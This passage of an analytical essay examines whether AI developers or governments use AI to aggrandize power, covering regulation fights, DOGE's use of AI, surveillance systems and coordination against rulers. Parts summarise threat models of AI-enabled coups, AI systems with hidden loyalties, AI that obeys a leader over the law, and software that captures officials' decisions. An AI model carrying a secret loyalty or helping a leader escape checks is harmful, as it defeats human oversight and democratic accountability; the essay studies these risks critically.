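- government power to block risky training; and
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

The wait is meant to slow cumulative gains. If a company now takes six months to develop each new generation of models, a 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight and a half months. Over two years, the company would produce fewer than three new generations instead of four. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could do other useful work during the wait. Amodei does not support a general pause.

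Support from outside Anthropic was limited. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception", and Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term normally means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. Here the suspicion would be that a leading company wants rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't.

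That suspicion has a sound basis in economics. An audit costs roughly the same whether a company is worth $1 billion or, like Anthropic, close to $1 trillion. Limiting the rules to frontier developers would reduce the problem, and the FRONTIER Act's lighter requirements for smaller companies are meant to do the same. But a company approaching the frontier would still face new costs just as it began to compete. Sacks has connections on the other side of the argument, as executives at his venture capital firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, according to Irwin and colleagues.

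Government power to block training and the wait between generations would restrict Anthropic even if it had no competitors, so neither looks much like a way to keep rivals out, although both might hurt a weaker rival more. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is more persuasive for expensive paperwork, which burdens a large company only slightly. Even if he is partly right, capture is different from aggrandizement, because a company that invites the state to stop its own training runs is accepting a new check, however well it expects to do under it.

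A company also risks little by proposing rules, especially when they are unlikely to pass. Legislation had largely stalled while Republicans controlled Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), though Amodei published his plan after Democrats had won both houses. A company that secretly preferred no rules could have written much the same essay. Readers cannot tell the difference, just as voters cannot distinguish an ideologue from a closet autocrat, so they have to judge the proposal by what it would do.

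### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Developers could also hand power to AI systems instead of keeping it. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

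Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

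An employee can believe that AI should eventually make the decisions without seeking power for the company, and that belief might even require the company to give up power. The belief would look more like aggrandizement if the company expected to control the AI that everyone else obeyed. The reported opinions of some staff are poor evidence of whether the company expects this, and they conflict with what it says it trains its model to do.

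Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes but less helpful in between. Software that reviews requests for treatment under Medicare is completing a task under rules that a government agency wrote, but it is also applying public policy to citizens who may go without treatment as a result. Kulveit and colleagues worry about such tasks accumulating. AI could end up doing most of the work of governing even if people always refuse to let it govern.

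### Firms that automate to save money

An insurer that replaces claims handlers with software can easily pass the cumulative-gain test. Suppose each system costs $1 million and saves $500,000 a year, and the firm spends all the savings on more systems. Savings from the first system pay for a second after two years. Two systems then pay for a third in one year, three pay for a fourth in eight months, and four pay for a fifth in six months. AI systems are also cheaper to multiply than human skill. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to train and can't be copied directly, whereas a firm can replicate an AI system for little more than the cost of computing.

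Cost-cutting fails the intent test because any power the firm gains over others is a by-product. An insurer can replace claims handlers with software without anyone there wanting power. It buys the software because the handlers are expensive, and would stop if the software came to cost more than they do. Chávez's supporters, by contrast, packed a court because the court could stop him.

The result of the checks test is less clear. Claims handlers can strike, refuse to apply a rule they consider unfair, or tell a journalist what the firm is doing. Automating their jobs removes these checks, whether or not anyone planned it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that harmful industries could also easily find competent AI workers, even if people refused the jobs. Some managers surely notice the advantage. In October 2024 dockworkers closed ports along the US East and Gulf coasts for three days in a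 dispute over pay and automation. A port operator that bought automated cranes mainly to prevent another strike would be weakening a check on purpose, so it would also pass the intent test, at least within its own port.

Even that operator would be an odd aggrandizer, because it would gain power over its workers but not over the courts, the press or the electorate. It would not claim a public mandate either, since a board answers to shareholders. Automating firms would resemble aggrandizers more closely if they used their savings to change the law in their favour, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. Politicians and journalists could then treat them much like any other lobby.

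Nor could one firm stop the process by changing its mind, as an aggrandizer can, because its rivals would carry on.

### Aggrandizers or trapped competitors?

A similar argument might excuse the frontier developers. Perhaps each would prefer to go more slowly but would lose too much by stopping alone. Their conduct in the market can't confirm this, because a company that wanted power would behave the same way. The following payoffs are invented, with higher numbers for outcomes the company prefers.

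| Outcome | Trapped competitor | Power-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the others slow down | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone slows down | 3 | 2 |
| Everyone races | 2 | 3 |
| It slows down while the others race | 1 | 1 |

A company trapped by competition and a company seeking power both do better by racing, whatever the others do. They differ only in that the trapped company would welcome a rule binding everyone, because it would rather all companies slowed down than all raced, while the power-seeker would oppose it. A company's attitude to common rules is therefore much better evidence of its motives than how fast it builds.

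By that standard, the companies differ. Anthropic has asked for binding limits and has funded a group that supports them. A trapped competitor would do this, but so might a company that expected to benefit from the rules. OpenAI's record is mixed. Altman backed the call for a slowdown, and the company has let in outside evaluators, but its president, Brockman, helped fund the campaign against state regulation. He used his own money, so the funding may not reflect what others at the company want.

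The donors to Leading the Future could point out that a New York law binds only some of the competition. Gage lists among their beliefs that regulation entrenches established companies and helps China, and on that view even a federal law is a kind of unilateral slowdown. If this is their real objection, they should support an international agreement that the US and China could both verify, which is close to what the employees' letter requested.

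"Aggrandizer" thus describes automating firms poorly and developers only partly. No developer passes all four tests on the public evidence. The campaign to override state AI laws fits best, because its backers deliberately set out to remove checks on an industry they profit from. But those backers are one group of investors and executives, and another part of the industry has spent heavily against the campaign. A race between developers explains more of their behaviour than aggrandizement does, but it does not explain their lobbying, which they could stop without falling behind in research.

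The next Congress may provide a better test. Hashim expects a bill requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models to pass in the first months of 2027. Developers who have called for common limits would have to decide whether to support these. If they lobbied privately to weaken a bill that bound their rivals equally, it would be much harder to describe them as trapped.

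## What if a government uses AI to aggrandize itself?

Governments already control the police, the tax office and the army, so they have a more direct route to power than any AI company. If a president or prime minister used AI to escape the checks on their power, the loss of human influence would have an aggrandizer after all.

### Replacing officials who might refuse

Leaders who aggrandize themselves need staff, who can disobey them. In December 2002, much of the workforce of Venezuela's state oil company joined a strike against Chávez. He dismissed about 18,000 employees and broke the strike, but the company lost many of its experienced engineers and managers.

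AI could make such a purge much cheaper. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI that surpasses human experts could help a few people take power:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone, most likely the head of an AI company, hides a loyalty in systems that the state later installs.
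- **Exclusive access.** A few people have much stronger AI than everyone else and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Secretly loyal AI systems and exclusive access to AI capabilities could lead to a sudden coup, but openly loyal systems suit an aggrandizer better because a leader can present them as administrative reform. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the president go ahead.

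*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why human officials are harder to command than AI systems. Officials fear prosecution, have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and have their own moral and political commitments. Some also talk to journalists or Congress. The public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. AI systems would have none of these motives unless somebody built them in.

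Developers could train AI to follow the law even when a leader objects, as Forethought recommends. But a president who disliked the AI's refusals could ask for a different model, and switching models would take far less time than replacing a civil service.

### Control of the whole bureaucracy

Loyal staff are of limited use to a leader who can't tell them all what to do. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that American presidents have never really controlled the bureaucracy, whatever the constitution allows, because it has nearly three million employees and a president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would run every memo and draft rule through it, so it could apply the president's likely views even to subjects the president had never thought about,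 such as wetlands permits. Aides would check a few decisions from time to time to keep the model accurate.

Spot checks would give the president less control than this suggests. Suppose the model misjudges the president's wishes in 2 per cent of cases. Aides who check 100 decisions have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. But if the government makes a million such decisions a year, 20,000 will be wrong, and the aides won't know which. The president and whoever trained the model would still both have more control than they do today.

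Some people would welcome this because voters across the country elect the president, so officials who stall the president's policies can also frustrate the voters. Rozenshtein replies that bureaucratic friction may be "a feature, not a bug". The democratic argument is strongest when officials block something the president campaigned on. It is weak for the thousands of matters that never came up in the campaign, and it doesn't justify illegal orders.

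AI would also let a government watch more people and enforce more rules. Rozenshtein worries about a state that punishes every violation, because legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would overlook minor cases. Forethought worries more about selective enforcement against opponents, which an aggrandizer would probably prefer. Suppose that 100,000 firms break a minor reporting rule each year and inspectors can examine 1,000 of them at random. A newspaper that criticizes the government and breaks the rule has a 1 per cent chance of getting caught. If software finds all 100,000 violations, the government can prosecute the newspaper for a real violation and ignore the other firms.

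### Surveillance in democracies and autocracies

Governments of very different kinds already use AI for surveillance and policing. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems in six countries. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchase and testing to its current use. Their sources were public, such as audits, procurement notices and investigative reports. At each stage they looked for features that could support any of six authoritarian practices: expanding coercion, weakening accountability, keeping safeguards only for show, controlling information, punishing people pre-emptively and excluding particular groups.

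| System | Use | A problem that Sania and colleagues highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Police, businesses and residents' associations track number plates | Police often give vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little |
| Facial recognition vans, Britain | Police look for suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | Amsterdam screened welfare applications for fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
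| Lavender, Israel | The army identified suspected militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target; the army says they verify targets properly |
| IJOP, China | Police monitor people in Xinjiang | It combines medical, location and other data on Uyghurs |
| Sfera, Russia | Moscow metro passengers pay by facial recognition | Police used it to detain protesters |

Sania and colleagues found no clear division between democracies and autocracies in these features, though they had expected large differences. They also found that both centralised and fragmented systems can escape oversight. Few institutions can veto a centralised system run by the security services. Responsibility for a fragmented system such as Flock's is shared by the company, the police and thousands of camera owners, so no single decision can end the abuse.

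The comparison can't show how much regime type matters, since it covers only one system per country and the systems do different jobs. Sania and colleagues looked only for features that help authoritarian practices and left features that restrain those practices to later research. This could make democracies and autocracies look more alike than they are. Amsterdam, for instance, abandoned SlimmeCheck after audits found bias. But the British and American systems were still expanding, as were those in Moscow and Xinjiang.

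### The Department of Government Efficiency

On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary body that Elon Musk led in practice, to cut federal spending and staff. Rozenshtein reports that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort replies to an email that offered federal employees deferred resignation. DOGE then asked employees to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to assess whether their work was critical. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could detect loyalty or dissent, but does not show that DOGE used it this way.

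The evidence is much better for DOGE's cuts at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), because DOGE staff had to testify. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that they admitted using ChatGPT to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The Miami Herald reports that one former employee said he had not defined "DEI" in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT's results went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's own staff.

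In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in funds Congress had appropriated. The notices bore the signature of Michael McDonald, then the agency's acting chair. He had relied on information from subordinates, according to the Free Speech Center, but the SDNY Blog reports that the court found DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end.

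In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) called this the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history. She ruled in May that DOGE had no lawful authority to cancel the grants and that the government had violated the rights to free speech and equal protection. Her order permanently blocks the terminations.

DOGE could have done all this without AI. At half an hour per grant, ten people could have reviewed all 1,400 grants in under two weeks. People still chose the target and the ideology, and using ChatGPT mainly meant that DOGE didn't have to find ten people able and willing to do the reviews.

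A second ruling came on 20 October 2026, when Judge Denise Cote found that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the Privacy Act by sharing millions of employees' records with DOGE. The government had given no credible reason why DOGE needed them, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026), written for the EFF, which supported the plaintiffs, notes that the ruling came about 20 months after the events and that the court has yet to decide on a remedy. The plaintiffs want DOGE's agents to delete any copies they still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The government argues that no further relief is necessary, according to The Dispute Index's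 *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026).

The government has also won in court. In September 2026 a judge dismissed one of the first lawsuits over DOGE and the Treasury's payment systems, because DOGE had ended and there was too little evidence that it had withheld payments. Moore (2026) reported the dismissal in *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* for RedState, a conservative site.

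Congress did much less than the courts to restrain DOGE. In July 2025 it cancelled about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting at Trump's request, which gave some of the administration's cuts a legal basis. In May 2026 O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that a more assertive Congress "does not seem imminent". Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and can then issue subpoenas, but Trump can veto their bills.

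People still disagree about whether DOGE was an instrument of aggrandizement. Its supporters saw an elected president taking charge of an unaccountable bureaucracy. The NEH case resembles aggrandizement in its effect, since the executive overrode Congress's control of spending, but less so in its method, because aggrandizers usually take care to stay within the law. The courts stopped the grant terminations, though only after 13 months.

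Federal agencies kept adopting AI after DOGE ended. By April 2026 they listed 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. That total doesn't show how many of these uses replaced an official's judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

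### Officials who only sign

At the NEH, the agency's head signed the notices and DOGE chose the grants. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a possible future in which officials also sign the decisions, but the AI systems that carry them out limit what the officials can do. Officials would learn which orders the systems reject and stop giving them. Sahoo and Shenk call this institutional capture. Their paper is a technical threat model and claims no political result, so it offers a useful concept but no evidence that this is happening.

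Ordinary software has already limited governments in a milder way. In May 2022 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's finance minister, said that old computer systems made it hard for the government to raise some benefits in the middle of the year, though he admitted that this sounded like an excuse. Later that month he announced one-off payments of £650 to low-income households instead. Enough people still knew how to arrange an alternative, but a government that had automated most of its administration might have fewer such people.

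Sahoo and Shenk distinguish institutional capture from authoritarian consolidation, in which leaders use AI to reduce opposition and accountability. Consolidation requires a human political project. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether anyone in government could change the result. DOGE's officials could have taken any grant off the list, which a minister under institutional capture could not do. But an aggrandizer could claim that the system left no choice, and outsiders might find that claim as hard to check as Sunak's explanation.

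### If the checks go first

Unintended disempowerment could also make it easier for a later leader to aggrandize power. Forethought expects citizens to be less able to resist backsliding once their government can fund itself with taxes from AI companies. Job losses could cause turmoil, which previous research has linked to both coups and backsliding.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each election has a 5 per cent chance of producing a leader who wants to escape all checks, and that such a leader succeeds one time in ten while the state depends on people. Over ten elections, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 per cent. If automation raises the success rate to six in ten, that chance rises to about 26 per cent, even though would-be autocrats are no more common.

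Moscow's Sfera is a small example of this order of events. The city introduced it as a more convenient way to pay for the metro, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. But Russia was already an autocracy, and Sfera may have had a political purpose from the start. Another reason for caution is that Norway and other established democracies stayed democratic despite having oil, although oil replaced only taxes.

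Aggrandizement could also come before automation. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Whatever Trump's reasons, agencies with weaker inspectors can automate with less scrutiny, even long after he leaves office.

An aggrandizer who relied on AI would gain obedient staff but would depend on the AI's supplier. In 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused the department's terms for using Claude. According to Techdirt's *administrative procedure act*, a federal court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, and the court permanently blocked the measures. A supplier's ability to refuse is a new check on the executive, but a fragile one, because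 the government can turn to a more willing company or use a model that anyone can download. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama.

The claim that the AI case has no villain is therefore true of only one route. Even if nobody sought the loss of influence, somebody may take advantage of it. Observers looking for an aggrandizer might find nobody while the state is ceasing to depend on people, and then find one when it is too late to rely on strikes or official refusals. Removing that person would not make the state depend on people again.

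### Which defences work against both?

Some defences work whether or not the executive intends to expand its power. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress approve advanced AI before the executive uses it in the functions most open to abuse. Legislators could then consider what a system would replace without having to prove bad intent. But the president could veto such a law or interpret it narrowly, and Rozenshtein expects any legislation of this kind to face these obstacles. The law would also require approval only for the functions Congress listed, so gradual disempowerment could still proceed through routine functions left off the list.

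Keeping human officials in important posts would help too. They can refuse an aggrandizer's orders, and they preserve the skills an agency needs to stop using an AI system. But keeping them would raise wage bills and slow services, and some officials will obstruct lawful policies as well as unlawful ones.

Other defences work mainly against an aggrandizer. An AI system that obeys the law would refuse to help with an illegal coup but would carry out lawful automation, and a patient aggrandizer can change the law first. Forethought also wants governments to develop military AI with several suppliers, so that one company cannot build a hidden loyalty into all of it, but this would not make the army depend on human soldiers again.

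Running separate AI systems in separate agencies makes them harder for a president to take over, but it can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for them, as Sania and colleagues' account of Flock shows.

Similarly, measures to keep AI under human control could help a president abuse power. Sahoo and Shenk suggest keeping the power to verify, revoke and recover AI systems in simple components, independent of the systems that do everyday work. That would help officials who had lost control to their software. But a president who alone held those powers could also use them to disable any system that refused an illegal order. Requiring a court or a legislative committee to agree would reduce that danger, though it would slow the response in a real emergency.

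## How do citizens coordinate against rulers who break the rules?

A legislature can forbid a president to disable AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but the rule will hold only if the president would face consequences for breaking it. Courts and legislatures rely largely on officials, voters and protesters to impose those consequences. Each of these people is safer and more effective when others act too, so defending a limit on power is a coordination problem, in which each person will act only if they expect enough others to.

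### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analysed this problem as a game. A ruler can stay in power with the support of either of two groups, A and B, so a violation of rights fails only if both groups challenge it. Suppose that each group's rights are worth 3 to it and that a challenge costs 1. If the ruler violates both groups' rights, they end up with these payoffs:

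| | B challenges | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| **A challenges** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 0 |
| **A acquiesces** | A gets 0, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If each group expects the other to challenge, both challenge, because 2 is better than 0. If each expects the other to give in, both give in, because 0 is better than −1. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither group can do better by changing course alone. Rulers might therefore respect rights in one country and violate them in another, even though people in both value their rights equally.

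The difference is what people expect of each other. If a group thinks the other will challenge with probability p, its expected gain from challenging is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 1/3.

A cleverer ruler would violate only A's rights. B then has nothing at stake and would lose 1 by helping, so A, expecting no help, does not challenge the ruler. Weingast's answer is that the game repeats, so B may defend A today if it expects a ruler who gets away with this to violate B's rights next. With the numbers above, B loses 1 now to protect 3 in every later round, which is worthwhile if it cares about each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. If the ruler also offers B a bribe worth 1, that fraction rises to two-fifths.

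### Cutting the violation into slices

A ruler can avoid resistance from the two groups by moving in small steps, much as an incumbent can avoid being blocked by a court. Suppose the ruler takes the same rights in ten slices, each worth 0.3 to each group. If a group still loses 1 by challenging the ruler, resisting one slice leaves it 0.7 worse off than giving in, even when it is certain the other group will join. Neither group wants to resist, so better coordination would not help. After ten slices each group has lost the full 3, which a single joint challenge could have prevented at a loss of 1 to each.

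Resisting one slice makes sense only if people treat it as a precedent for the rest. Suppose there are ten slices, that stopping the first stops them all, and that letting it pass leads to the other nine with some probability.

| Chance that the first slice leads to the rest | Amount at stake | How sure a group must be that the other will join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Resistance never pays |
| 0.3 | 1.11 | 90% |
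| 0.5 | 1.65 | 61% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 33% |

People who doubt that one small violation will lead to more need to be much more confident that their allies will join them before they will act. Both groups of citizens also have to interpret the violation the same way, since an alarmed group gains nothing by challenging the ruler if the other is not worried enough to join.

Delay makes this worse. When six slices have gone, the remaining rights are worth 1.2, and a group has to be 83 per cent sure that the other will resist too. When seven have gone, only 0.9 is left, and even people who see where the process is heading have no reason to resist unless they could also win back what they have lost. The best time to resist is at the start, but that is also when there is least evidence of a pattern.

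The example assumes that citizens lose as much by resisting a small violation as by resisting a large one. If they lost 0.1 by resisting each slice, the ruler would gain nothing by slicing. Some forms of resistance do become easier when the violation is small, since a lawsuit over one clause takes far less effort than a general strike. But a judge who defies the government may lose her career over a small case as easily as over a big one, and filling a square with people takes about the same effort whatever the grievance.

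### What a constitution or an election adds

With a written rule, each group can know what the other will treat as a violation. A constitutional limit of two presidential terms is a bright line because everybody can recognise a third term and knows that others will recognise it too. A bright line can also make a small violation worth resisting again. A president who stayed one extra day after losing an election would take very little from anyone that day, but few people would expect it to end there.

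Weingast calls a limit on rulers' power self-enforcing when officials find it in their own interest to respect it, because they expect citizens to act together if they don't. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to law in general. Ordinary people can punish offenders without a central authority, for example by refusing to deal with them, but only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the standard must be clear, public, stable and general. A ban on "abuse of power" would be unclear, because a president's supporters and opponents could each apply it sincerely and reach opposite answers.

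Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argues that even if the threat of rebellion can make a ruler hold elections, citizens can't replace elections with a threat to rebel whenever the ruler governs badly. That threat would not be credible, because people see different evidence of how well a government is doing. Someone who has just lost a job can't tell how many others are angry. A known election date and known rules give everyone the same signal. If the ruler cancels the vote or blatantly rigs it, people can rebel at the same time and for the same reason.

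An election result also shows citizens how popular the incumbent is. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) models elections purely as this kind of public signal. Voters who learn that most of the country rejected a leader can expect many others to protest with them if that leader refuses to leave office.

Citizens find it harder to coordinate against a ruler who cheats when losers claim fraud after every election, even honest ones. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Marinov and Hyde, 2014) argues that reputable foreign observers help by making justified accusations more believable and unjustified ones less so.

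### The game in the laboratory

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) tested Weingast's game on 522 students at an American and an Australian university. The students played in groups of three, with one leader and two responders, and the instructions used neutral labels instead of political terms. A successful attack cost each victim 6 and earned the leader 3. The leader could attack both responders, or attack one and pass 1 of the gains to the other. An attack failed only if both responders paid to challenge it.

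Leaders soon learned not to attack everybody. Nearly half of the attacks on both responders came in the first ten rounds, and the responders jointly defeated 69 per cent of those early attempts. After that, 95.5 per cent of attacks had a single victim. In the later rounds of each session, leaders used this divide-and-conquer tactic at the following rates:

| Grouping | Responders could not communicate | Responders could communicate |
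|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for all 50 rounds | 67.4% | Below 45% |

Each responder sent the other one private, non-binding message about whether they intended to challenge. The message from the responder who stood to gain from the attack mattered most. When both said they would challenge, they jointly defeated the attack in 48 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the grouping. When the responder who stood to gain did not say they would challenge, the two jointly defeated it in at most 4 per cent of cases.

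Repetition helped less than Weingast's argument might suggest, because leaders could use it too. Among the eight-round games that leaders came to dominate, there were nine in which the favoured responder had challenged the first attack alone. In eight of those nine, the leader attacked that responder next. When Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels each round, so that a leader could not tell who had helped the victim, joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent of attacks.

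Free conversation works much better than a one-word message. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), it raised successful joint resistance from 15 to 58 per cent. Privacy also matters. In related experiments where leaders could read the messages, responders wrote different messages, and leaders used them to choose their targets. Cason and Mui also replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of attack and resistance as among individuals.

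The students in the laboratory had only a few dozen dollars at stake, while real citizens may risk their careers or lives. Real citizens also have parties, unions and newspapers to organise them, which the students lacked. But the students had the advantage of all knowing exactly what the leader had done and what it had cost. They still often failed to resist, so people who also disagree about whether an abuse has occurred are likely to find resistance harder.

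### Stolen elections

In the "colour revolutions" of 2000 to 2005, protesters brought down the governments of Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan after elections they believed those governments had stolen. People in these countries had already put up with serious corruption for years. A driver who refuses to bribe a policeman, acting alone, risks a night in a cell without changing how the police behave.

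A stolen election changes that calculation because it affects the whole country at once, so nobody has to act alone. Larger crowds also lower each protester's risk. If the police can arrest 1,000 people, the chance of arrest is 1 in 2 in a crowd of 2,000 but 1 in 200 in a crowd of 200,000. Success is also worth more, because reversing the fraud puts somebody else in office. People have a reason to protest immediately, since the false winner will soon be sworn in. By election day, the opposition has often agreed on a candidate, and foreign reporters have arrived to watch.

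In Ukraine, recordings that appeared to implicate President Leonid Kuchma in serious crimes drew at most 50,000 protesters in Kyiv from 2000 onward, but the fraudulent presidential vote of November 2004 drew hundreds of thousands. Some of them held back at first to see whether the police would shoot. In Serbia, Slobodan Milošević conceded within two weeks of the September 2000 election, after perhaps 700,000 people had gathered in Belgrade.

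These four colour revolutions succeeded, but protests over the Belarusian election of March 2006 failed. Even with a perfect signal, each person has a reason to stay at home while others take the risk. Security forces also refrained from armed attacks on the protesters in all four revolutions, so these cases provide little evidence about what coordination can achieve against a government that is willing to shoot.

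### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea provides a more recent case, in which a president crossed a bright line on live television.

- **About 10:27 pm, 3 December 2024.** President Yoon Suk Yeol declares martial law and accuses the opposition of anti-state activities. A military decree then bans all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and puts the media under military control.
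- **By about 11 pm.** Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, has called the declaration wrong and promised to stop it. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreams his journey to the Assembly and asks citizens to go there. Police block the gates, and he and other members climb the fence.
- **Around midnight.** Special forces land by helicopter while a crowd gathers outside. Staff pile furniture against the doors. Soon after 12:30 am soldiers break windows and enter the building.
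- **About 1 am, 4 December.** The 190 members who have reached the chamber, out of 300, vote unanimously to end martial law.
- **About 4:30 am.** Yoon announces that he will lift it.

South Korea's constitution made coordination much easier. It obliges the president to end martial law when a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so people knew to go to the Assembly and knew that its members had to vote. Koreans also remembered May 1980, when soldiers enforcing martial law killed protesters in Gwangju, so they already understood why a ban on political activity was dangerous.

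Eighteen members of Yoon's party joined the vote. The opposition had enough votes without them, but their support showed soldiers and officials that the conflict was more than a quarrel between parties. But most of the party boycotted the first attempt to impeach Yoon on 7 December, and the Assembly did not impeach him until a week later.

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. The formal check worked because people who could have overridden it were reluctant to do so. Even so, if the soldiers had reached the chamber half an hour earlier, the members might never have voted.

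### How aggrandizers avoid the bright line

Few losses of power begin at a moment as identifiable as 10:27 on a Tuesday night, and it is unclear whether one caused by AI would include such a moment. Aggrandizers have good reason to avoid them. In The Monkey Cage's *Electoral Fraud* (2009), a political scientist suggests that rulers in the region learned from the colour revolutions to falsify results before election day, because last-minute fraud had proved an unreliable way to hold on to power. The students who played leaders in the laboratory learned something similar within ten rounds.

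Bermeo finds the same shift worldwide. Observers largely agree that open fraud on polling day has become rarer, although electoral misconduct as a whole has not. Governments now keep rivals off the ballot, pack electoral commissions and restrict access to the media long before anyone votes. As one diplomat put it, "only amateurs steal elections on election-day". Several studies attribute the change to the spread of election monitoring, which encouraged subtler methods by making crude fraud riskier. Other researchers dispute this explanation. If it is correct, the observers whom Marinov and Hyde recommend protect the count partly by shifting the cheating to other parts of the electoral process.

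Bermeo remarks that slow slides often lack a "bright spark" to set off protests. Changes to district boundaries or voter registration can seem too technical to bring out a crowd. Court packing is easier to present as a danger, but a government can easily discredit the judges and journalists most likely to object by calling them special interests or relics of a discredited old order. It can also dismiss foreign-funded civic groups as tools of foreign powers, and each group then tends to resist alone.

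Bermeo gives another reason for weak resistance, unrelated to how visible the violations are. Executive aggrandizement usually happens where a majority already supports the leader and the opposition is divided or discredited. A more visible violation would not prompt much more resistance if most people approved of what the leader was doing.

Still, leaders who misjudge a step can provoke a quick response. *Beautiful Spark of Democracy* (Van Lit, 2025) compares Senegal in 2011 and 2012, an unambiguous case, with Poland's treatment of its judges in 2017 and 2018. In June 2011 Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed letting a candidate win the presidency in the first round with only a quarter of the vote. Crowds gathered outside parliament behind the slogan "Don't touch my constitution", and Wade withdrew the plan the same day. In Poland, large protests in July 2017 persuaded President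 Duda to veto two of three bills on the courts. He signed revised versions that December, which raised the same concerns but drew smaller crowds.

### Divided defenders

Ambiguous laws can divide people who would unite against a coup, as Haggard and Kaufman argue. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, call the underlying doubt "regime uncertainty", because people can't tell whether they are seeing policies they merely dislike or an attack on democracy itself. They find that it splits defenders of democracy into three camps:

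- **Cautioners** see some violations but no imminent danger, and want to stick to ordinary opposition in parliament and the courts.
- **Alarmists** see an imminent danger and favour extraordinary measures such as general strikes or election boycotts before it is too late.
- **Strategic alarmists** see the same danger but think that drastic action would put off the public, so they mostly work through normal politics.

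All three camps appeared during Turkey's 2010 referendum. Many liberal voters accepted the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes", judging each amendment separately and finding more good than bad. Alarmists read the same text alongside the government's earlier appointments and rhetoric, and some wanted a boycott. Some strategic alarmists distrusted the government but voted yes anyway, hoping this would reduce polarisation and keep the government on a democratic path. The camps disagreed about how likely the first slice was to lead to the rest.

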